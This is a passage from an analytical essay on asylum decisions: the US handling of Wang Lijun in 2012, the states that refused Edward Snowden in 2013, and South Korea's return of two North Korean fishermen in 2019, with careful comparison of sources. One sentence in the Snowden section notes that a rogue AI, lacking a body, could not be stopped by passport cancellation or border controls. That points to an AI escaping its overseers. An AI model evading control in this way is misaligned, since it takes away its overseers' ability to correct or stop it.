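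The consulate was small, with about thirty Americans who mostly handled visas and trade. The consul general, Peter Haymond, was out of town, so his subordinates took the case and alerted the embassy in Beijing, which alerted Washington. These details come from *Frenzied Hours for U.S. on Fate of a China Insider* (Myers and Landler, 2012), a New York Times report that relies heavily on anonymous officials. Wang arrived at 1:30 a.m. on Monday, Washington time, and left a little after 10:30 a.m. on Tuesday, so officials in Washington had one full working day to decide what to do with him.

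Wang accused Gu of involvement in Heywood's death and described corruption in Bo's family. A congressional official told Myers and Landler that Wang was not always coherent, but "he did provide some good insights". The Americans briefed the British early on about the murder allegation. William Hague, the British foreign secretary, learned of the Heywood case from his officials on 7 February and told them to press China for an investigation, according to the Foreign Office's *Foreign Secretary statement concerning the death of a British national in China*.

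Chinese police soon surrounded the building and asked the diplomats to hand Wang over. The police numbered in the hundreds, according to The Guardian's *Chinese police chief suspected of trying to defect visited consulate, US confirms* (2012). Some had come from Chongqing, outside the province, and were loyal to Bo. The diplomats let Wang telephone officials in Beijing who he hoped would help him. Late on 7 February an official from a Beijing ministry escorted him out past the local police. The Chongqing government announced that he was receiving "vacation-style treatment" for stress. Victoria Nuland, the State Department's spokeswoman, said that he had left "of his own volition".

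### Where the accounts conflict

Besides Xinhua and Myers and Landler, three news organisations published detailed versions of the stay. One is in Solomon and Barrett (2012), in *U.S. Saw Top Cop as Risky Asylum Candidate*, a Wall Street Journal report. Another is reporting by Reuters that appears in Al Arabiya's *Did U.S. fumble chance to peer inside China's secretive leadership?*

The third organisation, the Washington Free Beacon, is a conservative news site that used the case to attack the Obama administration. Its article *Defection Denied* came out in spring 2012, when President Obama was running for re-election. *Clinton Turned Away High-Level Chinese Defector to Assist Beijing Leaders* followed in 2016, when Hillary Clinton, who had been secretary of state in 2012, was running for president. The site seems to have had real sources inside the government, but it gave too little support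 for the claims that nobody else reported.

| Account | Length of stay | Did he ask for asylum? | Who decided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myers and Landler | 36 hours | Yes, but diplomats headed off a formal application | The State Department |
| Solomon and Barrett | 30 hours | Asylum was never a serious option | Unclear; White House staff knew during the stay, the president only afterwards |
| Al Arabiya | 24 hours | He may have hinted at it | Unclear; officials consulted at a high level |
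| Washington Free Beacon, 2012 | 30 hours | Yes | The vice president's office |
| China Daily | 33 hours | Yes, on a form | Not stated |

The disagreement about time is the easiest to settle. Xinhua gave exact times and had no obvious reason to falsify them, and 30 and 36 hours are both fair approximations of 33. Myers and Landler also write that Wang arrived in the evening, but a 36-hour stay would then have lasted until the morning of 8 February.

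The State Department said publicly that Wang had never asked for asylum, and it still held that position in September 2012, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former police official linked to China scandal faces charges* (2012). But according to an internal Communist Party report from March, quoted by the Washington Free Beacon, Wang filled out an asylum form "upon request by the American side". Each government had an interest in its own version. China was preparing to charge Wang with defection, and an application would help prove it. The Americans would look worse if they had refused an application than if they had never received one.

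Wang probably did ask for asylum. In October 2013 Clinton told Chatham House, a London think tank, that he "did not fit any of the categories" for asylum, according to the BBC's *Hillary Clinton*. That would be an odd thing to say if he had never asked. The two governments may also have been using the word "asylum" differently. An American consulate cannot accept an asylum application, so the State Department could deny having received one even if Wang had asked in writing.

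The accounts agree that the consulate did not get Wang's documents. Officials told Myers and Landler that he brought papers containing accusations against Bo and Gu but did not hand them over, and one said the papers were technical descriptions of police investigations. The Free Beacon's 2016 article reports that Wang also claimed to have internal Party and government documents, which he withheld as leverage and would have released if the Chongqing police caught him. It adds that he was carrying several hundred thousand dollars in cash. If so, he had probably planned to leave China for good.

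Wang had left some of his best evidence with people he trusted. *Wang Lijun sentence to 15 years* (2012), a news report reprinted by MCLC, a mailing list for China scholars, cites Xinhua's description of a blood sample from Heywood and a secret recording of Gu confessing. Wang asked a police ally to give the blood sample to investigators only after he was in Beijing. Like Tolkachev, he held back his strongest material until he knew who would receive it. That was sensible, but it meant the Americans had to judge him mostly on his word.

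The accounts conflict most sharply over who made the decision. According to the Free Beacon's 2012 article, officials from the State Department, the Justice Department and the National Security Council staff debated it by teleconference. Michael Posner, the State Department's senior human rights official, wanted to get Wang out of China and before a federal judge in California. Antony Blinken, Vice President Joe Biden's national security adviser, feared that Beijing would cancel a visit by China's vice president, Xi Jinping, and his view prevailed. Myers and Landler's sources said instead that the State Department made the decision itself after informing senior White House officials.

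The evidence that Biden's office overruled the State Department is weak. It comes from unnamed officials, and the Free Beacon retreated from the claim in 2016. Its article that year reported that Blinken and other aides wanted the State Department to resolve the case quickly, but the site could not learn whether they had pressed Clinton to give Wang to Beijing. The article put most of the blame on Clinton. Biden's staff may well have voiced their worries about the visit, but the State Department had its own reasons to refuse Wang, so Biden's office may not have needed to overrule it.

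The consulate's cables might settle the matter. The Free Beacon reported at least three exchanges between the consulate and Washington during Wang's stay. Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, the Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked the State Department to hand over all its communications on the case by 17 February. Nuland said that day that the department was working on the request, according to a briefing transcript from ENEWSPF (2012). More than two months later, the committee had received nothing.

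### Could the Americans have got him out?

Officials told Myers and Landler that one reason for heading off an asylum application was the difficulty of getting Wang out of China. They were almost certainly right that it would have been difficult. Chengdu is deep inland, and the police knew where he was within hours. John Tkacik, a former State Department China specialist who criticized the administration, told the Free Beacon that a secret escape was impossible once they knew.

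Other former officials told the Free Beacon that the CIA could have smuggled Wang out if the consulate had kept his visit secret. But the consulate had little chance of doing that. The site also reported that some of the consulate's Chinese employees informed for the local security services, and that Wang had just slipped away from a surveillance team, which would have been looking for him.

The lack of an escape route is a weaker reason for not letting Wang stay in the consulate. Fang Lizhi had no safe way out of the Beijing embassy in 1989 either, and he stayed for about a year. Clinton wrote in her memoir *Hard Choices*, quoted by the Free Beacon, that "we also couldn't keep him in the consulate forever", but that does not explain why he couldn't have stayed for a few months.

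The danger to the consulate is a better explanation. The State Department's walk-in guidance forbids granting refuge when doing so would endanger a post's security, and at one stage about thirty Americans faced armed police who answered to Bo. Because Wang could ruin him, Bo had more reason than the central government to do something reckless. But the danger was probably greatest in the first hours. The Free Beacon reported that police from Chengdu later replaced those from Chongqing, and after that a longer stay would have been mainly a diplomatic problem.

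### An enforcer's record

Clinton's main public explanation was Wang's character. At Chatham House she said he had "a record of corruption, of thuggishness, brutality" and had been Bo's enforcer. American law bars asylum for anyone who has taken part in persecuting others, and a news report on her remarks, *Clinton reveals US role in high level* (2013), concluded that the bar would probably have applied to Wang because of his treatment of Bo's political enemies.

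His claim was also weakened because his fear of a former boss, whose wife he had accused of murder, did not obviously fit any of the five grounds for persecution in the refugee definition. American courts have sometimes treated exposing official corruption as a political opinion, so his claim was not hopeless, but he had helped to conceal the crime he was now exposing.

None of this explains the refusal by itself, because Wang could not have received asylum at a consulate even with a clean record. But the consulate could give temporary refuge to someone in imminent danger, and the State Department's rules on refuge did not exclude people who had persecuted others.

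Clinton said in London that there were no grounds for letting Wang move in, but she wrote in her memoir that handing him over to the men outside "would effectively have been a death sentence". Under State Department rules, that was a strong ground for refuge. The consulate in effect gave him refuge for 33 hours, and the real argument was about how long it should last.

Wang's record probably mattered more for political reasons. A long stay would have forced the administration to defend him in public while the Chinese government listed what he had done in Chongqing. "This was a policy enforcer for a governor, not some freedom fighter," a senior official told Solomon and Barrett.

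The critics replied that an embassy should hope to see policemen walk in. The Free Beacon cited walk-in guidance from 2010 that lists "members of the national police and the military" and "political party officials" among the people who may turn up with valuable intelligence. It argued that the list proved Clinton wrong when she said Wang did not fit any category. But Clinton was talking about who qualifies for asylum, while the guidance lists people whom diplomats should be ready to receive, some of whom may not qualify.

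The critics are right that an intelligence service doesn't need its sources to be good people, and a policeman who did a party boss's dirty work will usually know more secrets than a dissident. The government could also have brought Wang in on parole, as it could any defector of special interest. Kenneth deGraffenreid, a former intelligence official in the Reagan White House, told the Free Beacon that "we're not putting these people in for the Nobel Peace Prize". He pointed to Ion Pacepa, a Romanian intelligence chief whom the United States accepted in 1978. But Pacepa was in West Germany when he defected, so the Americans did not have to get him past the Romanian police.

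### What he knew, and who wanted it

American officials told Reuters that Wang's information was of marginal intelligence value. They doubted his credibility, regarded the affair as a local sideshow and did not think it threatened the Party's control of the country. One said his material was a low priority for intelligence collection on China. Another said colleagues who would normally have heard about the murder allegation learned of it only after the press reported Wang's visit.

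These officials had an interest in playing down a man their government had turned away. Their account is also hard to reconcile with another detail from Reuters, that the government had blocked even some top officials from reading the cables about him. Governments don't usually guard minor matters that closely. The secrecy might explain why the allegation did not circulate, though the government may have imposed it only once the case had become embarrassing.

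Wang's most sensational claim, that Gu was guilty of the murder, turned out to be essentially true, and the scandal ended Bo's career. Clinton admitted in her memoir that "we had no idea how explosive his story would prove". The consulate had some excuse for underestimating it, because Wang was agitated, had a motive to smear Bo, and would not hand over his papers.

It is harder to know what else Wang could have told the Americans if they had been able to question him for months. DeGraffenreid called him "pure gold" because the United States had so few sources inside the Chinese government. An anonymous Chinese journalist told the Los Angeles Times that Wang had a habit of wiretapping his superiors and had been caught recording calls between another Chongqing official and President Hu Jintao. If this one account is true, Wang may have known a good deal about the national leadership as well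 as about Chongqing.

The Free Beacon also saw confirmation of his value in his trial, where the court heard that he was "a state functionary who knew state secrets". This is weak evidence, because Chinese law punishes such officials more severely for defecting, which gave prosecutors a reason to describe him that way.

Wang's information was most valuable to people in Beijing, where the central leadership was about to choose its successors and he could supply evidence against one of the most ambitious candidates. The British government also had an interest, because the dead man was British. For the United States, the murder of a foreign businessman was useful mainly for what it revealed about Chinese politics, and Wang had told the Americans much of that before he left. The Free Beacon reported that the CIA had gained some valuable information from him. Keeping him would have given the Americans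 a longer debriefing, his documents and perhaps his recordings, which might have been very valuable, but they would have had to question him in a besieged consulate.

### Xi's visit and the party struggle

Xi Jinping, who was expected to become China's next leader, was due in Washington on 13 February, six days after Wang left. White House officials called the trip "an investment in the future" of relations with China (Rhodes, Blinken and colleagues, *Press Briefing on the Upcoming Visit of Chinese Vice President Xi Jinping*, 2012). They did not expect major agreements, because Xi was not yet in charge. But Biden was hosting the visit and had spent about ten hours with Xi in China the previous August, so a cancellation would have been both a personal and a diplomatic embarrassment.

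Xi's visit gave the White House a strong reason to want Wang out of the consulate quickly, but it is harder to show that the visit changed the outcome. Giving Wang to Beijing protected the visit, but it also solved the problem of the police outside and spared the Americans from housing him for a long time, so officials might have chosen it even if no visit had been planned. On 9 February China's deputy foreign minister, Cui Tiankai, said the incident had been "resolved quite smoothly" and would not affect the trip. He doesn't seem to have said what would have happened if Wang had still been in the consulate.

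American officials also wanted to stay out of a fight inside the Communist Party. Kenneth Lieberthal, who had advised President Clinton on Asia, asked what the United States would gain by getting involved and called the case "a Chinese on Chinese affair". Orville Schell of the Asia Society said it would be "incredibly foolish" for the United States to intervene publicly in an internal Chinese feud.

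The Americans kept quiet in public, but once Wang was inside the consulate, they could not avoid affecting the struggle. If they had turned him out, Bo's men would have caught him and might have suppressed the evidence. Instead they handed him to the central government, whose leaders could remove Bo. This helped those leaders against Bo, though it was probably the least provocative choice, since theirs was the government with which the United States had diplomatic relations.

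### A surrender to Beijing

A senior official told Myers and Landler that Wang "was not tossed out," and that is fair. The Americans in effect took a middle course between sheltering him and expelling him. They listened to him, kept him away from Bo's police and let him call people he trusted. Clinton wrote that they also contacted the central authorities and suggested that he would surrender voluntarily if Beijing would hear his testimony. She told Chatham House that Wang "kept saying that he wanted to get the truth to Beijing" and that the Americans replied that they could arrange it.

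The arrangement worked because the Chinese state was divided. Bo and the central leadership both wanted Wang, but Bo needed him silent, while at least some people in Beijing could use his evidence. According to the officials who spoke to Reuters, Wang believed the central government would protect him because it had the same enemies in Chongqing as he did. Kudirka and Medvid had no such option, because every Soviet official they could have turned to wanted them back for the same reason.

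Clinton's supporters told the Free Beacon that Wang had never really meant to flee China and had gone to the consulate to escape capture and alert Beijing. His telephone calls fit that explanation, but the asylum request and the reported cash do not. He may have hoped to reach America and turned to Beijing after the Americans refused, as the Free Beacon maintains, or he may have had both plans from the start.

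Nuland's phrase "of his own volition" is true only in a narrow sense. No American physically forced Wang to leave, and he negotiated with the people who collected him. But the Americans had told him he could not stay or have asylum, and the police were waiting outside, so he could choose only which Chinese officials would arrest him. American diplomats had twice questioned Medvid, under poor conditions, about whether he was going home freely. Nobody has described a similar interview with Wang.

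The Americans were also risking his life by relying on the central leadership to find him more useful alive. They said they had protected him by turning him over to the central authorities, but Myers and Landler reported in April that he could face the death penalty if convicted of treason. The only condition Clinton mentioned was that Beijing should listen to him, and no one has described a promise about how the government would treat him afterwards.

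They also agreed to say nothing about the case, and Clinton wrote that "the Chinese were grateful for our discretion". Their silence made it easier for Beijing to accept the arrangement, but it also meant that few outsiders would know enough to ask what had happened to Wang.

The gamble succeeded in that Wang survived. On 24 September 2012 a court in Chengdu sentenced him to fifteen years in prison for defection, abuse of power, taking bribes and "bending the law for selfish ends", according to Radio Free Asia's *Wang Gets 15 Years* (2012). Rights activists criticised the trial because the only information about it came from official statements. Wang's lawyer called Xinhua's account mostly accurate, though she disputed a bribery accusation.

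Wang's 15-year sentence was light for a high official who had gone to the Americans, and his evidence against Bo probably helped him. Gu had received a suspended death sentence the month before, and Bo got life imprisonment in 2013. Hu Shuli, editor of the Chinese magazine Caixin, wrote that Wang had no choice but to go to the consulate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former police chief in China gets 15-year sentence in scandal* (2012). She blamed the lack of checks and balances in the political and legal system.

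Michael Pillsbury, who had advised Republican presidents on China, feared that the refusal would discourage other people with evidence of corruption from coming forward. Admiral Strauss had made a similar argument to Eisenhower in 1956. This claim is difficult to test because people who decide not to approach an embassy are not recorded. A Chinese official who watched the case would have learned that the Americans might keep him alive for a day or two, and that he would need something Beijing wanted.

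### Fang Lizhi and Chen Guangcheng

The American embassy in Beijing sheltered two other Chinese citizens whose cases officials and critics compared with Wang's. The embassy at first resisted sheltering even Fang, a prominent advocate of democracy, until President George H. W. Bush's administration decided to let him stay.

By sheltering Fang, the United States gave the Chinese government something to bargain with for a year. In November 1989 Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, proposed a package in which China would let Fang and his wife leave, the United States would lift sanctions, and the two countries would work towards several big economic deals, according to China Change's *A Young Political Prisoner in the Grand Picture of US-China Diplomacy* (2016). Fang left in 1990, officially for medical treatment.

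Chen Guangcheng was a blind, self-taught lawyer who had campaigned against forced abortions. He escaped from house arrest in April 2012, less than three months after Wang's visit and a week before Clinton was due in Beijing for annual talks. He broke his leg during the escape. Clinton told Chatham House that she knew his case would cause trouble with China but saw it as "an example of American values in practice". "I finally just made the call," she said, and American officials went to collect him.

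Chen did not ask for asylum, and at first he wanted to stay in China. After a few days he left the embassy for a Beijing hospital under a deal between the two governments. Within hours he heard of threats against his family and changed his mind about staying. Clinton went back to Dai Bingguo, a senior Chinese official, who told her, "We never want to talk about this man again with anybody." China eventually let Chen go to New York to study.

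Chen has disputed Clinton's claim that the Americans did what he wanted throughout. BuzzFeed News' *Chinese Dissident Disputes Hillary Clinton's Version Of His Escape From China* reports that he accused the White House of deciding to stop helping him get online while he was in the embassy. But he also credited Clinton with letting him in.

Intelligence value does not explain why these two men got shelter and Wang didn't, since Wang almost certainly knew more state secrets than either of them. The diplomatic calendar doesn't explain much either. Clinton took Chen in just before her talks with Chinese leaders, so an upcoming high-level meeting was not enough to make the Americans refuse someone. Xi's visit may have weighed more heavily because the White House was hosting it, but Clinton's talks in Beijing were also important.

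Reputation is a better explanation. Fang and Chen were well-known dissidents, and handing either of them over would have badly hurt the United States in public opinion. Wang had few admirers abroad, and human rights groups had more reason to criticise him than to campaign for him. "This is not the Dalai Lama who walked in the door," Lieberthal said. The administration could refuse Wang and expect complaints mainly from its political opponents.

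The other important difference was that the Americans had somewhere else to send Wang. In 1989 the central government was pursuing Fang, so there was no friendlier Chinese authority to take him. Wang's immediate enemy was Bo, a regional boss, and Beijing could protect Wang from him if it chose to. The first deal for Chen would similarly have left him in China, dependent on the government's promises. It collapsed because he could still change his mind in a hospital, with his case drawing worldwide attention. Wang, by contrast, was already in the hands of the Ministry of State Security, and he did not appear in public again before his trial.

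## The states that refused Edward Snowden asylum, 2013

In most of the earlier cases only one government had to decide, so it is hard to say what another would have done. In the summer of 2013 Edward Snowden asked more than twenty governments for asylum, most of them on the same night. This time the United States was the origin state, and it pressed those governments to turn him away.

Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had given journalists secret documents about the agency's surveillance of telephone and internet traffic. American prosecutors had charged him with espionage. On 23 June he flew from Hong Kong to Moscow without a valid passport. He spent 39 days in the transit zone of Sheremetyevo airport before Russia gave him temporary asylum.

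Snowden was a defector in the broad sense, though he did not offer to work for any of the states he asked. A rival intelligence service might have learned a great deal from him, but most of the governments he approached could read his documents in the newspapers without taking him in. He had some value as a witness. In 2014 a German parliamentary committee voted unanimously to invite him to testify about the NSA, and opposition parties sued to make the government let him testify in Berlin.

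### Twenty-one requests

Late on 30 June Sarah Harrison, a legal adviser from WikiLeaks, gave a Russian consular official at the airport Snowden's asylum requests to 19 states. WGBH (2013) reprinted the WikiLeaks statement that named them. Snowden had already applied to Ecuador and Iceland, which brought the total to 21. On 5 July he applied to six more states, which WikiLeaks would not name because of "attempted US interference", according to the International Business Times' *NSA Whistleblower Edward Snowden Adds Six Countries to Asylum Shopping List* (2013).

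Two newspapers listed the answers, in The Guardian's *Edward Snowden asylum* (2013) and a Los Angeles Times graphic by Williams, in *Edward Snowden's asylum requests*. They classify a few states differently, partly because The Guardian's list stops before the offers of early July. Together they give roughly this picture:

| Answer | States |
|---|---|
| Refused | Brazil, France, Germany, India, Italy, Poland |
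| Said he had to apply from their territory | Austria, Ecuador, Finland, Iceland, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Switzerland |
| Gave no answer | China, Cuba |
| Offered asylum | Bolivia, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Gave him temporary asylum later | Russia |

Few of the refusals came with reasons. Less than two days after Harrison handed over the request, India's foreign ministry announced that, "following careful examination", it saw no reason to agree. Guido Westerwelle, the German foreign minister, promised a review "according to the law" but said he "could not imagine" that the request would succeed. Brazil said it would not grant asylum and would leave the request unanswered. In December, when Brazilians were furious about American spying on their president, their foreign ministry said the July request had been an unsigned fax that it could not authenticate.

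The Polish foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said Snowden's application did not meet the requirements. "Even if it did, I will not give a positive recommendation," he added, according to the South China Morning Post's *Snowden asks 19 more countries for asylum*. His Italian counterpart, Emma Bonino, told parliament that Snowden had to apply in person, and that the government would not find his request acceptable "on a political level either".

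### Refusal by procedure

The other governments that cited the territorial rule mostly gave no further reason. The rule was real, and American law has a similar one, but it did not always force a government to refuse. Norway's deputy justice secretary said that the authorities could in theory admit someone who was important "for foreign political reasons", but that he saw no such reasons in this case. A Swiss embassy official said that Switzerland made exceptions for people whose lives were in danger, which did not seem to be true of Snowden. A French spokesman said that France sometimes issued a temporary document so that a person could travel there to apply, according to the Avrupa Times' *Edward Snowden applies for asylum in 20 countries* (2013).

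These governments could therefore have let Snowden come and apply, but chose not to. The Norwegian and Swiss officials had even formed a view on part of his case without interviewing him. But a procedural answer let a government avoid saying whether he was a persecuted whistleblower, which would have angered Washington, or an ordinary criminal, which would have angered many of its own voters. Williams calls the rule "a technical barrier" that saved these states from having to decide.

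Some of the nine states that answered on procedural grounds might have given Snowden a fair hearing if he had reached them, so not all nine answers should be read as disguised refusals. Austria's interior minister said her country would not deport him if he arrived, because there was no international arrest warrant.

Snowden could not reach the countries that required asylum seekers to apply from their territory, largely because the United States had cancelled his passport. In the State Department's *Secretary Kerry Interview With Elise Labott of CNN* (2013), Secretary of State John Kerry said that officials had done this within two hours of prosecutors making the charges public. A Justice Department spokeswoman denied that Snowden was "marooned", saying the United States was ready to issue him a travel document. But the document would only let him return home, the journey he most wanted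 to avoid. The territorial rule and the cancelled passport each did limited harm alone, but together they shut him out of most of Europe. They worked because he had a body that airlines and border guards could stop, which a rogue AI would not have.

A week earlier, Hong Kong had let Snowden leave on procedural grounds, saying that the American extradition request did not comply with its laws. The White House spokesman, Jay Carney, replied, "We are not buying this was a technical decision," according to the Washington Free Beacon (2013). The United States had good reason to be suspicious, but it made no such complaint when European governments refused Snowden asylum on technical grounds, because those decisions suited it.

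### What Washington asked for

After Hong Kong let Snowden go, the Department of Justice said it would seek cooperation from any other country he might try to enter. In the State Department's *Secretary Kerry Interview With Margaret Brennan of CBS* (2013), Kerry said that the United States had notified all the countries in Latin America and that they were "on notice". RIA Novosti's *US Talking to Potential Asylum Countries About Snowden's Return* (2013) reports that on 2 July Kerry's spokeswoman, Jen Psaki, described contacts with a broad range of countries that could be "transit spots or final destinations". The next day she said the United States had been "crystal-clear on what we want to happen".

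Amnesty International called the American efforts to block Snowden's asylum claims serious violations of human rights, according to JURIST's *AI* (2013). Amnesty argued that he had an "unassailable right" to claim asylum. The United States held that he was a fugitive and that states routinely help one another catch fugitives. Amnesty's argument is weak against the extradition requests, because a state can receive one and still consider an asylum claim. It is much stronger against the American decisions to cancel his passport and urge governments to reject him before hearing his case.

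On 1 July, while in Moscow for a meeting of gas-exporting countries, the Bolivian president, Evo Morales, told Russian television that he was willing to consider an asylum request from Snowden. When he flew home the next day, France, Portugal, Spain and Italy blocked his aircraft from their airspace, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Snowden still seeks asylum offer; U.S. ‘ready to take him back’* (2013). The aircraft landed in Vienna, where Austrian officials looked through it and did not find Snowden.

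Nobody has shown that the United States asked for the plane to be blocked. French, Spanish and Portuguese officials denied giving in to American pressure. Portugal said it had allowed the overflight and refused only a landing, for technical reasons. President Hollande of France said he had received conflicting information that Snowden might be on one of several aircraft, and that he gave permission as soon as he knew whose plane it was. He did not say who had supplied the information. A former American official told the Los Angeles Times that allies would see a request to stop a fugitive's flight as routine, so it would probably not have required any special pressure. This is plausible, and it would mean that the European officials could truthfully deny giving in to pressure even if the United States had made a request.

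If the diversion was meant to discourage asylum offers, it backfired. CELAC, a group of Latin American and Caribbean states, protested that the Europeans had endangered Morales. On 5 July President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela offered Snowden asylum, and President Daniel Ortega of Nicaragua said his country would take him "if the circumstances permit it". Morales offered asylum the next day. He and Maduro had both sounded sympathetic before the diversion, but neither had committed to granting asylum.

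### Ecuador changes its position

Ecuador had seemed the most likely host. It had sheltered Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, in its London embassy since 2012. On 22 June 2013 its consul in London, Fidel Narváez, issued Snowden a one-page pass to travel to Ecuador "for the purpose of political asylum", according to NDTV (2013). Snowden later wrote that he could never have risked leaving Hong Kong without it.

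By 24 June Kerry was urging Ecuador not to grant asylum. On 26 June Robert Menendez, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, promised to block the renewal of Ecuador's trade preferences if it took Snowden in. The next day Ecuador's government announced it was giving up the preferences, saying they had become an "instrument of blackmail", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ecuador quits U.S. trade deal to avoid ‘blackmail’ over Snowden*. It also offered the United States $23 million for human rights training.

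Ecuador began to retreat on the same day that it waived its US trade preferences in apparent defiance. It disowned the consul's pass, and an official said that Snowden was not on Ecuadorean territory "as the law requires", according to the South China Morning Post's *Ecuador waives US trade rights after threats made over Snowden case*. Ecuador also gave up fairly little by waiving the preferences, since local business leaders already thought Congress was unlikely to renew them. It had far more to lose in a wider quarrel, because more than 40 percent of its exports went to the United States in 2012, as Beittel (2013) reported to Congress in *Ecuador*.

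Vice President Joe Biden called President Rafael Correa of Ecuador on 28 June and spoke to him for about half an hour. Correa said Biden had made "a very courteous request" to reject Snowden. He replied that Ecuador would consider the American opinion but decide for itself, and complained that the United States had not returned several fugitives Ecuador wanted.

Two days later he said that the consul had made "a serious error" and that Snowden was in Russia's care, according to WBUR's *Ecuador President* (2013). On 1 July he said that Ecuador had never meant to help Snowden leave Hong Kong and would not give him a document to leave Moscow, according to The Guardian's *Ecuador says it blundered over Snowden travel document* (2013). "Ecuador has never done this," he said of helping an asylum seeker travel between countries.

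The earlier threats explain Ecuador's retreat better than Biden's call, which cannot have started it because Ecuador had disowned the pass the day before. Santiago Basabe, a political scientist in Quito, thought the government had at first intended to take Snowden and then realised the possible consequences. The call may have made the retreat easier, since Correa could present himself as answering a polite request rather than giving in to the senators he had called badly brought up.

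Irritation with Assange also played a part. Correa said that Assange had called the consul at four in the morning to warn that Snowden was about to be captured. The Irish Times' *Ecuador revokes Snowden travel document* reports that Ecuadorean diplomats complained in leaked letters that Assange could appear to be "running the show". But this irritation explains only why Correa cancelled the pass, not why he didn't issue a proper one from Quito, as he could have done.

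Some Ecuadorean officials told the Associated Press anonymously that Ecuador had made detailed plans to receive Snowden, but that the Russians would not let him leave or let an Ecuadorean aircraft collect him. Correa dismissed this: "We don't have long-range aircraft. It's a joke." The officials may have wanted to excuse a failure, but the pass and Basabe's view fit their account better than they fit Correa's claim that Ecuador never intended to help.

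On 9 July the foreign minister, Ricardo Patiño, said in Democracy Now!'s *Ecuador’s Foreign Minister on Snowden, Assange & Latin American Resistance* that Ecuador was still studying the request. He pointed out that many people had escaped Latin America's dictatorships without passports, which weakened Correa's objection. But Ecuador made no offer, even though three of its allies now had. In October, RFE/RL reported, Correa said that Ecuador would consider an application if Snowden entered any of its embassies. By then Snowden was free to visit the one in Moscow, but he already had asylum in Russia.

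### Who refused and who offered

Eight of the 21 states belonged to NATO, the American-led military alliance, and none of them made an offer. Neither did Brazil, India or the European states outside NATO (Austria, Finland, Ireland and Switzerland), so a state did not have to be an American ally to refuse. Extradition treaties do not distinguish the states that made offers from those that did not, because every state on the list except China and Russia had one with the United States.

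Opposition to Washington better predicts which states offered asylum. All three Latin American offers came from members of ALBA, a left-wing alliance that Venezuela had founded as an alternative to American-led trade partnerships. Snowden had asked five ALBA members, but Ecuador gave him a procedural answer and Cuba did not answer, so even among America's opponents an offer was far from certain.

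Dependence on American trade helps explain Ecuador's caution, and Bolivia had less to lose because the United States had withdrawn Bolivia's trade preferences years before. But the United States was also the largest export market for Venezuela and Nicaragua, and both offered Snowden asylum. Williams attributes the German, Indian and Polish refusals to trade and political ties with Washington. That may be right, but none of the three governments gave it as a reason.

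The states best able to get Snowden out were mostly unwilling to take him. European governments could have given him papers for a short flight from Moscow. The willing governments were across the Atlantic, and the obvious route ran through Cuba, which did not say whether it would let him pass. Morales and Maduro were both in Moscow with aircraft at the start of July, and both went home without him. Maduro's later offer included neither a plane nor travel documents. An offer Snowden could not take up still annoyed Washington, but it did Venezuela much less harm than having him in Caracas would have.

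Twenty-one states is a small sample, but it can provide some evidence. Excluding Russia, where Snowden already was, leaves 20 states, five of them ALBA members. If the three offers had fallen at random among the 20, the chance that all three would come from ALBA members is (5 × 4 × 3) / (20 × 19 × 18), or 1 in 114. But the offers were not independent, because they came from allies within about a day of each other, after the same insult to one of them. If they amounted to a single decision, the chance that it would come from an ALBA member is 5 in 20, which is too high for the pattern to be much evidence of anything.

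The sample also cannot show how much American pressure mattered, because every government knew what Washington wanted before it answered. Finland might have refused Snowden even if the United States had said nothing. Ecuador is more informative because its position changed within a week while his claim stayed the same. Even there, the American threats coincided with the quarrel over Assange and perhaps with Russian obstruction. The threats probably helped change Correa's mind, but they also gave Morales and Maduro something to defy.

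## South Korea's return of two North Korean fishermen, 2019

The two North Korean fishermen whom South Korea sent home in November 2019 were accused of helping to kill sixteen of their shipmates. This was a much graver accusation than the one American prosecutors made against Edward Snowden, of leaking secrets, which many people abroad didn't regard as a real crime. The fishermen were 22 and 23, according to the news report *South Korean officials convicted over forcibly sending North Koreans home* (2025), and probably knew nothing that an intelligence service would want. They asked to stay in the South, but President Moon Jae-in's government handed them over, and years later South Korean courts convicted senior officials for it.

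### Five days

The men had sailed from the port of Kimchaek in August on a squid boat with a crew of nineteen. According to the South Korean government, three of the crew killed their abusive captain in late October, then killed the other fifteen so that nobody could report it, waking them two at a time. The three returned to Kimchaek, where North Korean authorities arrested one of them. The other two fled south in the boat. South Korean navy ships chased them around the sea border for about two days and seized them on 2 November.

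Under questioning they confessed to the killings, and both wrote statements saying they wanted to defect. South Korean agencies usually spend weeks questioning people who arrive from the North, but officials decided to send these two back two days after capturing them. On 5 November they asked the North whether it would take the men, and it agreed the next day. On 7 November police took the men, blindfolded and bound, to Panmunjom, the truce village on the border, and handed them over.

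The government announced the handover only after it had leaked. A press photographer in parliament had taken a picture of a message about it on a presidential official's phone.

### The government's reasons

The Moon government called the men "dangerous criminals", VOA reported. Its unification ministry, which handles relations with the North, said that they would endanger the public and that, having committed a serious non-political crime, they could not count as refugees. The Refugee Convention's crime exclusion uses the same language. According to Park (2026), in a court report for the Korean news site Pressian, the ministry also concluded that it could not trust their stated wish to defect, because they had come south while running away from a murder.

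The last of these reasons is the weakest. The men had tried to outrun the South Korean navy, and the unification minister, Kim Yeon-chul, told parliament they had spoken of dying in their homeland. But they apparently said this in the days after the killings, when they decided to sail back to Kimchaek, not when they were asked where they wanted to live. When they wrote their statements, they faced probable execution in the North, so they had strong reason to mean what they wrote. The ministry may have been right that they had no political motive, but they could still have sincerely wanted to stay, even if their motive was a bad one.

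Public safety was a more serious concern, but the two men would have endangered the public only if a court had been unable to convict them and had let them go. The South Korean constitution does not allow a conviction when the defendant's confession is the only evidence against him. The bodies were in the sea, and the third man was in a North Korean cell. Defenders of the return could therefore argue that the alternative was to release two mass murderers.

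But the government did not try to find out whether it could convict the men. South Korean courts accept one accomplice's confession as support for another's, so each man's statement could have strengthened the case against the other. The boat might also have held physical evidence, but South Korea returned it to the North the day after it returned the men.

Some critics doubt that the killings happened at all. The New York Sun's *Cruelty and Arrogance of South Korean Presidents on Display in Seoul Courtrooms*, an opinionated article, argues that Moon's aides "blindly accepted" a North Korean claim and that two men could not have killed sixteen without leaving signs of a fight. But in the official account, three killers attacked their victims two at a time at night, and the two prisoners had confessed. They were very probably guilty of something terrible. Still, no court tested the confessions,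 and by returning the men, the government lost the best chance of doing so.

### Nationals of the South

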